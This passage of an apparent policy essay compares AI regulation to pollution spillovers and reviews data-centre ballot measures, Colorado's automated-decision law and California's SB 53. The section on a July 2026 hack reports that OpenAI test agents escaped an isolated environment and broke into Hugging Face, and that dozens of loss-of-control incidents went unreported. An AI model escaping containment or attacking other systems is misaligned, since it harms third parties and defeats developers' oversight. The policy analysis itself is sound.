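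Even the sulphur market did not account for where the smoke went. It reduced total emissions, but a Midwestern power station could buy permits from a plant in the West and send more acid rain to the Northeast. Revesz proposes basing permits on the damage where the pollution lands, so a plant whose smoke reached a vulnerable area would need more permits for each tonne it emitted.

The federal government represented both Kentucky and Indiana, so in principle it had reason to account for pollution that crossed from one state into the other. But besides a wide enough territory, a regulator needs rules for measuring such pollution and officials willing to enforce them.

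### Rivers that cross borders

Tall chimneys show that states could export pollution and had reasons to. Estimating how much they exported is harder, because border areas differ from other places in many ways. For example, cities often grow along rivers that form borders, and they would pollute those rivers even if the border were elsewhere.

Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, avoided this problem by using the different dates at which states took over the Clean Water Act's permit programme. She measured summer water quality at 501 river monitoring stations from 1973 to 1995, using an index of five common pollutants. She compared each station with itself over time to remove the effect of anything permanent, such as a large city on the bank. Once the upstream state ran its own programme, water quality at stations across the border was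 4% lower. Quality within the state that had taken over hardly changed, so the states don't seem to have become lax in general.

The estimate isn't especially robust. When Sigman used annual averages instead of summer ones, the effect fell to 2% and was no longer statistically significant. A 6% decline on rivers that run along state borders also lost significance when she changed how she classified the stations. The estimated harm was also small. Sigman used a survey of what households would pay for cleaner water to estimate the environmental cost to downstream states at $17 million in 1983, excluding their extra clean-up spending. Another study that used the same survey valued the benefits of the whole Clean Water Act at $11 billion a year.

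Sigman doesn't think her results necessarily support more central control. Federal standards already existed, but states could still neglect their neighbours because they wrote the permits and carried out most of the inspections. Because the cost is so small, the advantages of state control may well outweigh it. A subsidy or fee based on the harm a state does to others could also work better than taking the programme away from it.

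State borders in the United States don't move, so Sigman couldn't examine what happens when a border comes closer to a stretch of river. In Brazil, counties often split, encouraged by federal subsidies and lenient rules, according to *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026). The number of counties rose from 4,124 in 1988 to 5,507 in 1996, when a constitutional amendment effectively stopped the splitting. Brazilian counties can fine polluters and, more importantly, use zoning to decide where people may build, including housing without sewers.

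Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, combined the changing borders with 5,989 water measurements from 372 pairs of monitoring stations. They measured biochemical oxygen demand, which rises mainly with sewage. If a county's leaders care only about their own residents, they should allow more pollution near the border where the river leaves the county, because fewer of those residents live downstream. As this predicts, pollution rose by 1.5% to 3% with each kilometre closer to that border, and each additional border that a stretch of river crossed raised it by about 3%. Satellite images of night-time lights also showed more settlement growing up beside rivers in the downstream parts of counties.

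Counties don't split at random, and a fast-growing area might both seek independence and pollute more. To check for this, Lipscomb and Mobarak analysed the data as if the splits had happened some years earlier than they did. The pattern along the river disappeared, so it didn't predate the new borders. They also looked at signs of soil erosion, which comes largely from farming and is harder for a county to control, and found no consistent border effect. The evidence that pollution climbs fastest in the last few kilometres before a border is weaker, because few stations were that close.

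The effects could matter to people who use the rivers. Lipscomb and Mobarak estimate that a new border near a typical station would raise pollution there by about 9%, to just below the level at which the water becomes unsuitable for recreation.

Brazil has since set up river basin committees, where counties, states and water users negotiate. Pollution rose by 2.1% per kilometre towards the border where there was no committee, but by only 0.3% where there was one. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, since only 23 stations had a committee during the study. Lipscomb and Mobarak also report that the border effect disappears where neighbouring mayors belong to the same party, which would suggest that parties make local leaders consider their neighbours. However, this result deserves little weight, because the estimated difference between mayors who share a party and those who don't is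 close to zero.

Studies of other borders have similar findings. Hatfield and Kosec, in *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, found that American metropolitan areas with more local governments have dirtier air, which lowers house prices by at least 3%. They used natural landscape features to separate the effect of having many governments from other differences between cities. Sigman's earlier *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* also suggests that governments neglect those downstream on rivers shared by countries, but the estimates depend on how she allows for differences between countries.

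### From pollution to AI models

Governments will probably neglect AI harms outside their borders for the same reasons. Brazilian mayors could leave the next county with dirty water without wanting to, just by putting their effort where their own voters would benefit. A state with ten AI investigators would probably assign them to hiring software that its residents encounter every week before having them examine whether a model could help hackers attack hospitals, most of which are in other states.

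The tall chimneys show why it matters what a law measures. If a state's AI law counted only incidents inside the state, a company could comply by trying out a risky product somewhere else first. A limit on the model itself would avoid this. Revesz objected that emission limits ignore the number and location of plants, but location matters much less for a model that people can use from anywhere.

Pollution also thins out as it travels. Sigman found that a state two borders upstream made almost no difference to water quality. Many pollutants also reach the place that produces them in large doses. A copy of an AI model, however, works as well on another continent as it does near the company that trained it. The developer's home state may therefore be in little more danger from a model than anywhere else, and may have less reason to restrain it than Indiana had to restrain its power station.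 Bargaining is also harder, because an AI model could harm people in every country, whereas Kentucky knew which plant to complain about and a basin committee can include every county on the river.

Carbon dioxide is a closer comparison because its effects are global. But a country that cuts its carbon emissions always reduces the total a little, whereas stopping its own companies from publishing a dangerous model may achieve almost nothing if a company elsewhere publishes one just as capable. On the other hand, a company that keeps a model on its own servers, instead of letting people download it, can correct it for every user at once, which no polluter can do with smoke it has already released.

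The river studies needed thousands of measurements taken over many years. Researchers could collect similar data on common AI harms, such as unfair rejections by hiring software, and check whether enforcement is weaker when the victims live in another state. They can't measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so they might not have evidence that a government neglected the risk until the damage occurs.

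Competition between states may also work differently for AI. In Oates and Schwab's model, a jurisdiction that sets bad rules loses capital to its neighbours. An AI company can't move its offices to escape a rule that covers everyone who sells in a state, and it may be unwilling to give up a large market. A large state therefore has less reason to relax its rules to keep a company, but it also has less to lose by making them too strict. Revesz notes that a state can profit from excessively strict standards when capital can't leave and many of the shareholders live elsewhere, which is a form of cost exporting. The threat of moving limits this less for AI models than for factories, although data centres are more like factories because they need a physical site.

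## Data centres and automated decisions, whose harms fall mostly inside one state

A data centre affects its neighbours, who can identify it as the source of their complaints. Automated decisions about jobs, homes and loans also affect people in particular places, even when employers in Denver and Dallas use the same software. If the theory supports local or state control over any part of AI, it should support it in these two cases.

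### How far a data centre's effects travel

The noise from a data centre's cooling fans and backup generators reaches the nearest streets. Cooling water may come from the town's supply, or from a river or aquifer that several towns share. The effect on electricity prices spreads further, because utilities may have to build power lines and generating plants for a large new customer and can pass the cost to everyone they serve. A regional grid can cover several states. The carbon dioxide from the power stations has global effects, and the computing serves users across the country and abroad.

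Under Oates's guideline, towns would handle noise and land use, states or regional bodies would handle electricity charges, and national governments would act together on carbon. The essay in The Regulatory Review points out that American states' utility commissions and environmental agencies already have decades of experience with electricity rates and water, and argues that Congress should leave the rules on how data centres operate to the states.

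For about 15 years states mostly tried to attract data centres. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, finds that until 2025 state laws on the subject did little beyond granting tax breaks. In the first half of 2026 states enacted 28 data-centre laws, many of which gave them more control over data centres. Oklahoma told electric companies to create special rates so that very large customers pay the costs they cause, even if they close a site early. Alabama's Public Service Commission will review large electricity contracts, and Idaho limited where data centres can buy cooling water. Washington and Maine cut back tax breaks. Both Republicans and Democrats passed such laws. President Trump's order against state AI laws had listed data centres among the subjects to leave to the states.

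### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC described all 41 as restrictions, but 13 asked voters to permit or support development. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election site Ballotpedia, reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centres and defeated all 13 in favour. Developers won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments.

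Five of the successful measures ban data centres outright, and another 12 ban only large ones or allow only a few kinds. Three in Maine impose six-month pauses. They passed a few months after the state's governor vetoed a moratorium passed by the legislature. Others set conditions. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or need more than half a million gallons of water a day. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory.

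*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of the measures and already has more than 200 working data centres. Voters there and elsewhere weighed jobs, investment and property tax against noise, land use, and demand for water and power. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

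Data centres are most likely to reach the ballot where residents have organised against them, so the places that voted were not a random sample. The poll suggests that opposition extends well beyond those places, at least in Ohio.

### Whether towns will block too much

Suppose a company proposes a data centre with the following effects, in millions of dollars over its lifetime.

| Effect | On everyone | On the town |
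|---|---|---|
| Noise, water use and loss of land | −40 | −40 |
| Grid costs that other customers pay | −20 | −1 |
| Carbon emissions | −10 | 0 |
| Local taxes and jobs | +30 | +30 |
| Value of the computing, after the company's costs | +100 | 0 |
| **Total** | **+60** | **−11** |

The town will refuse the project, although it would produce a net gain of $60 million for everyone combined. Under the share test, a ban has benefits of $70 million, of which the town receives 59%, and costs of $130 million, of which it bears 23%. With those shares, the town will adopt any ban whose total benefits exceed about two-fifths of its total costs.

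This assumes that the company has nowhere else to build. Suppose a second site would cost the company $5 million more but has fewer neighbours, so the harm from noise, water use and loss of land would be $15 million instead of $40 million. If everything else is the same, the first town's refusal produces a net gain of $20 million. Bans in the towns that mind most may push data centres towards places that mind less. The loss becomes serious when so many towns refuse that companies run out of good sites, and no town has a reason to consider that when it votes. The November results can't show whether the country is close to that point.

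Moving the data centre to another town does little to lower electricity bills if both sites are on the same grid, so the first town's residents would still pay their $1 million. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that electricity costs were among voters' main concerns. But a town can't lower regional prices with a zoning rule unless most of its neighbours adopt the same one. Voters may be turning to zoning because they have no say over the utility's charges and no other power to use.

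The usual reply to the worry that towns will block too many projects is that developers can compensate them. In the example, any payment above $11 million would leave the town better off, and the company could offer $20 million and still come out well ahead. The town would then take account of the computing's value to people elsewhere, because that value funds the offer. But the company can't offer the value its customers get beyond what they pay, so some worthwhile projects would still fail.

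Such a deal is harder to make than it looks from the arithmetic. The noise falls on a few streets while the tax revenue goes to the whole town, so a payment to the council may not reach the people who need it. Residents also have to believe that the company will keep its promises for decades. Perry, Ohio, addressed part of this problem in November by requiring developers of the largest data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected the outline terms for the village's negotiations with the data-centre company EdgeConneX. Grove City's rule lets a developer put an offer to the voters, whereas a complete ban leaves it nothing to bargain over without another vote.

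Tax breaks undermine compensation when they reduce what a data centre pays the community that lives with it. A state that exempts a project from local taxes may attract it away from another state, but the town where it would be built may then no longer consent to it.

Compensation can also lead to too many data centres. Only the town and the developer negotiate the deal, so it ignores the $19 million of grid costs that fall on other places and the $10 million of carbon damage. If the computing were worth $25 million instead of $100 million, the developer could still pay the town $15 million and make a profit, but there would be a net loss of $15 million across everyone affected. A state rule like Oklahoma's would prevent this deal if it made the developer pay the full $20 million of grid costs. The carbon damage would still be ignored until a national or international policy put a price on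 it. Local bargaining over noise and land therefore works best when higher levels of government have already dealt with the effects beyond the town.

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in "consequential decisions", such as those about a person's access to a job, a home, a loan, health care or education. The act would have required developers to document their systems and take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, and it also called for assessments of the risk of bias (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). Deployers, the organisations using high-risk systems, would have had to set up programmes to manage the risks, according to the law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

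Discrimination law usually makes an employer or landlord liable after harm occurs, and victims find it harder to sue the company that supplied the software. Colorado's act would have imposed duties on the supplier before anyone used its product.

The people such a law protects are mostly local. Most people who apply for a flat in Denver live in Colorado or want to, even if the owner lives elsewhere. States also want different rules. Texas considered a bill similar to Colorado's but cut it down, mainly to a ban on intentional misuse and a statement that existing discrimination law covers AI. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill. If Texans accept a greater risk of unfair rejection in return for cheaper screening, they bear most of that risk themselves.

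The software, however, is sold nationwide, and Colorado has less than 2% of the country's population. Whether this matters depends on what the state requires. Suppose it requires employers to have a person review rejected applications on request. Applicants for jobs in Colorado get nearly all the benefit, and employers there bear most of the cost, though some falls on out-of-state owners. Colorado's shares of the benefit and the cost are close enough for the state to decide sensibly.

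Suppose Colorado makes a software company improve its product, and the company supplies the improved version everywhere. Colorado's residents get about 2% of the benefit and, if the price rises equally for all customers, pay about 2% of the cost, so the shares match again. They no longer match if the state demands reports that help only Coloradans. If the reports cost $10 million and the company spreads this over its customers nationwide, Coloradans pay less than $200,000, so the state might demand the reports even if they are worth only $1 million. If 20 states each demanded a different report at that cost, the total would be $200 million, and each state would pay only a small part of the cost it imposed. A company that can price its product by state could prevent this by charging the extra cost only to customers in the state that caused it.

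### What survived the delays and amendments

The 2024 act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite his worry that it would "create a complex compliance regime". The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which opposes such laws, quotes that remark with approval. Attempts to amend the act in 2025 failed, but legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to stop the act, and two weeks later the Justice Department intervened against the state. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected it to take effect on 1 January 2027 (*A view from DC*, 2026).

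The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of reasonable care and the bias assessments. It keeps the idea that people should know when software has influenced an important decision about them and should be able to challenge the result. It covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, though insurers and health-care organisations have broad exemptions.

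A company must tell people that it uses such software. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then correct false data and ask for a review by someone with the authority to change the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". Developers must describe to their customers the software's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data.

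The new duties in Colorado's revised law are largely procedural, although PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. An employer could give every notice, hold every review and still reject too many qualified applicants from one ethnic group. Colorado's older discrimination laws have to address that outcome, and the replacement act confirms that they apply to both developers and deployers, with each responsible for its own share of the fault.

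Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct the violation. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the law would need 0.4 of a full-time post. That is very little for a law covering so many employers, landlords and lenders.

Arguments over the details have continued in Colorado. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between the final rules and the date the duties begin. The attorney general has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. At the same hearing in October, the privacy group EPIC called for stronger rules.

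California's rules on the same kind of software take effect on the same day, and Zweifel-Keegan's comparison shows how far two states' rules can differ without requiring different software. Suppose a program ranks job applicants and a trained manager weighs its ranking with other evidence before deciding. Colorado's law applies if the ranking affects the outcome, but California's rules don't apply because they cover only software that makes a decision without real human involvement. California also exempts many smaller businesses, while Colorado covers organisations of any size. Learning two sets of rules is a burden for an employer in both states, but the developer can sell both offices the same program.

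### How state AI laws divide

State AI laws mostly concern how AI is used. Researchers at New York University counted 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Fu and Phillips-Robins report how many states legislated on each main subject. A state can appear in more than one row.

| Subject of the 2024 laws | States |
|---|---|
| AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who did not consent | 22 |
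| AI in political advertising | 17 |
| New bodies to study AI's use and effects | 16 |
| Programmes to fund AI research | 15 |
| Imitation of a person's likeness or voice | 3 |
| Broad duties on developers and deployers | 1 (Colorado) |

Many of these laws hardly regulate anything. The 16 states that set up study groups and the 15 that funded research were learning about AI or promoting it. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that reports from 18 state committees stressed AI's benefits more than its risks.

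The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* sorts state bills by whether they regulate the model or its uses. About three-quarters of the bills it examined mainly regulated uses.

The centre thinks a federal law could take over regulation at the model level and leave states their traditional powers over uses. A high share of use-level bills supports that position, because such a law would then displace fewer state rules. The figure is also approximate, since the published summary doesn't give the number of bills or explain how the researchers classified mixed cases. But it agrees with the NYU count, which covers enacted laws and comes from researchers with no such proposal to defend. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, want a similar division, in which Congress governs the national AI market and states police harmful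 uses. They write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and would gain from fewer state rules on developers.

Later laws have mostly followed the same pattern. *The State of State AI* (Rice, 2025) found that in 2025 legislators moved away from broad frameworks towards narrower rules, often about transparency. Brennen counted 159 AI laws enacted by states that year and another 109 by 1 July 2026. The 2026 laws include 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination had almost disappeared by then, and only a few states had passed rules for the developers of frontier models.

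### When a use-level rule changes the model

A law that regulates only how AI is used can still force a developer to retrain its model. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of a law against fraud that makes AI developers jointly and severally liable for what their customers do, which means a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of those responsible. If a swindler uses a model to write letters and disappears with $1 million, the victim can sue the developer for all of it. The developer can't supervise every user, so it would probably train the model to refuse to write anything resembling such letters, and honest users in other states would get the more cautious model too.

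Other rules affect the developer because the user can't comply alone. Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* describes a proposal that would make health insurers disclose details of a model's training data, which they have only if the developer provides them. But a duty to disclose changes the model only if the developer dislikes what it would have to reveal.

The right level of government for a rule depends on whether those it covers can comply without altering the model, and whether they can limit any change to one state. An employer can add a human reviewer in Colorado alone. A software company can switch off a ranking feature for its Colorado customers, or put a filter around the model that works only there. None of these measures changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Retraining does, and few companies would want to maintain a separate model for each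 state. If anyone can download the model, even a filter may not last, because users can remove it.

Colorado's replacement act requires a developer to give its customers documents only if the developer sold or set up the software for consequential decisions, and it doesn't hold the developer liable for discrimination that results from a use the developer never intended. The act also exempts general chatbots if their terms forbid such decisions and nobody intends to use them that way. A company with a frontier model can therefore avoid most of the act by changing its terms of use. An employer who ranks applicants with the chatbot anyway probably still has to notify them, because the exemption no longer applies.

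The act could still affect how developers build models, because the person who reviews a rejection must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the software's output. A simple scoring program can list its factors, but a large language model's explanation of a ranking may not reflect how it produced that ranking. If the attorney general enforces the requirement strictly, employers in Colorado might have to use simpler software or let a person decide from the start. Developers who wanted their business would then have a reason to make their models easier to explain, although the act doesn't require it.

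## California's SB 53, a state law against catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, deals with disasters that could kill people anywhere, whereas Colorado's law on automated decisions mostly protects people in Colorado. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, which made California the first state with a law specifically for frontier models. California has about 12% of Americans and 0.5% of the world's people, so if the law prevents a pandemic, nearly everyone it saves will live outside the state.

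### What the law requires

*SB 53*, in GovBuddy's copy of the final text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A few duties apply to anyone who trains such a model. Most apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

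"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Bad medical advice that harmed a thousand people one at a time wouldn't qualify.

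A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Each company, not the state, writes the standard and must then follow it, so the law turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The company can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covers an accusation, which OpenAI denies, that the company broke the law with its model GPT-5.3 Codex.

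When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The "system card" that companies often publish with a new model counts if it contains this information. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the office, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year.

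SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An engineer on another team who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow definition of who is covered to late amendments.

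A large developer that breaks its publishing or reporting duties, or its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, but employees covered by the whistleblower rules can sue a developer that breaks those rules.

SB 53 mainly does the first of the seven jobs of oversight, gathering information. The state doesn't test models, can't refuse a release and doesn't compensate victims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a response to uncertainty. Early rules might entrench bad policy and late ones might leave people unprotected, so the state first collects evidence. One of the report's writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for the AI company Anthropic.

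SB 53 overrides any law adopted by a city or county since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Cities and counties keep their ordinary powers, such as limiting data-centre noise. The override probably prevents very little, because San Francisco, with about 0.01% of the world's people and a large share of the developers' staff, already had strong reasons not to act.

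SB 53 lets developers substitute federal rules for its own only on incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules, even if those rules don't require reports to California, but it must still publish its framework and risk assessments. A developer that breaks the federal rules also violates SB 53, so California could enforce them when a federal agency didn't, which the history of tall chimneys suggests could be useful. The act also doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

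### A hack below the threshold

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that about 700 AI agents attacked the site over two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. The state said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

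Under the law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Property damage counts only if it reaches $1 billion, the law's threshold for a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Companies therefore don't have to report most near misses. This is a serious flaw in a law whose main purpose is to gather evidence, because near misses are some of the best evidence about disasters that haven't happened yet.

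OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. A month later, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and compromise confidential information.

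Meanwhile California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older powers. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 publicly. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The company also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

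If Bonta's figures are right, his investigation uncovered dozens of incidents that the public didn't know about. The unfair competition law carries fines of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its publishing and reporting duties faces only fines.

### SB 1047 and the laws of New York and Illinois

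SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and would have required developers to have a way to shut their models down completely. Eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to veto it. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

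New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases and fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law dropped the ban and cut the fines. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states' laws now share the same basic template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds.

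| Law | Status | Main differences from SB 53 | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, shutdown capability, annual audits | 10% of the cost of computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, a new office to oversee developers | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
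| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027, audits a year later | Annual independent audits, broader override of local AI rules | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The Illinois audits check whether a company complies with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits could catch a company that ignores its own framework, but a company with a weak framework could pass.

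Levi and colleagues also say Illinois adds to a "patchwork" of state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the same three laws "essentially a national framework". The second description fits better so far, because a developer that satisfies the strictest version of each duty will have met most of the other states' requirements. It would fit less well if the states' amendments began to diverge.

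After the July hack and similar incidents at other companies, Newsom ordered state agencies in September to recommend rules stronger than SB 53's, including the shutdown requirement he had vetoed two years before. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as a change of mind prompted by public alarm. In the same month, the state enacted two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognised system for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

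The agencies' November recommendations include independent testing throughout a model's training and use, a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human help. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office. Newsom plans an order that would let agencies start preparing for the new rules before the legislature passes them, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026).

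### California's shares of the benefits and costs

Under the share test, California will adopt a rule when B/C is higher than c/b, the state's share of the costs divided by its share of the benefits. California's benefit share is 0.5% if a catastrophe would endanger everyone in the world equally, and 12% if it would affect only the United States, as a cyberattack on the American power grid might.

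California's share of the cost depends on who ends up paying. If developers passed the cost to customers everywhere through higher prices or later releases, California would bear about 4% of it, assuming spending on AI follows economic output. If the cost fell mainly on California's firms and workers, the state might bear half. If it fell almost entirely on outsiders, such as shareholders in other states and countries, California might bear as little as 0.1%. The last two figures are guesses, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

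| Who mostly pays | California's cost share | Benefits needed if the harm is worldwide | Benefits needed if the harm is only American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers everywhere | 4% | 8 times the costs | One-third of the costs |
| California firms and workers | 50% | 100 times the costs | About 4 times the costs |
| Outsiders | 0.1% | One-fifth of the costs | Less than 1% of the costs |

California could therefore regulate far too little or far too much. It would probably be reluctant to regulate against the risk of a worldwide pandemic, unless it can make outsiders pay. In two of the three cases, it would be too eager to regulate against an attack on the American grid, because customers and shareholders abroad would bear much of the cost and get none of the protection.

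The first row also depends on how we value lives. The 0.5% figure counts everyone equally. If we instead value safety by what people would pay for it, as economists often do, richer places count for more. California's benefit share then rises towards 4%, and its shares roughly match.

### Why California acted anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are nearby. People often cite this to explain SB 53, and having the developers in California does help the state find witnesses, enforce subpoenas and recruit people who understand the technology. But it also puts more of the cost inside the state, so on the share test it should make California more reluctant to act.

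The history of the bills fits that prediction fairly well. California rejected SB 1047, and lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed (Winshell 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Illinois, where none of the leading developers has its headquarters, was the first of the three states to require audits. Its bill, SB 315, passed almost unanimously, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. New York fits less well, because it weakened its bill even though it isn't the industry's main home. Three states are too few to prove much, but they show that a state can regulate the developers without being home to them.

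California's market may also be too large for a company to give up. The political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" in the 1990s, after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Carmakers wanted to sell in California and often found it cheaper to build one clean version of a car than two versions, so people in other states got cleaner cars too. Companies that already meet a strict standard may then want other governments to adopt it, because it would bind their competitors too.

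SB 53's effects spread even more easily than those of a car standard, since anyone in Ohio can read a safety framework that a company publishes for California. The size of California's market helps explain why companies comply, but not why Californians would want the law. A large market can't have been essential, because Illinois has less than 4% of Americans, and no company would leave even a small state just to avoid publishing a document.

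The low cost of the duties is a better explanation. Large developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards, so SB 53 required them to do more consistently what most of them already did. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year and Californians bear all of it. A pandemic that killed 10 million people worldwide would kill about 50,000 Californians if it struck everywhere equally. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, California's loss would be $500 billion. The law would pay for itself within the state if it reduced the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one in 50,000.

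Nobody knows whether publishing frameworks has even that effect. But a rule that cost $1 billion a year would need to reduce the chance by one in 500, and it is much harder to believe that a disclosure law could do that. A cheap rule can be worthwhile despite a very bad mismatch, which may be why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 didn't.

California's officials came to see AI as more dangerous after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other companies. That change explains the November recommendations better than low cost does, since independent testing and a cap on self-improvement could be very expensive. The state's share of the world's population hasn't changed since 2024, but if the total benefits of a rule look ten times larger, a state with the same shares of the benefits and costs will accept a rule that costs ten times as much.

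The share test also assumes that a government cares only about its own residents, but California's politicians want to influence people elsewhere. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Newsom's signing statement, in which he argued for shaping AI policy "beyond our borders" while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework. He released the November recommendations in Washington and asked Congress to adopt them. Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, spoke of a chance to "lead the nation", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

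Advocacy groups also had a part in SB 53, and an analysis by the California Legislature lists three as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Such groups can bring the interests of people outside the state into its politics, much as national parties can make a mayor consider neighbouring towns. Politicians who want a national reputation have a similar reason to help outsiders, but they may choose laws that are easy to announce even when others would work better.

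### The cost-exporting objection

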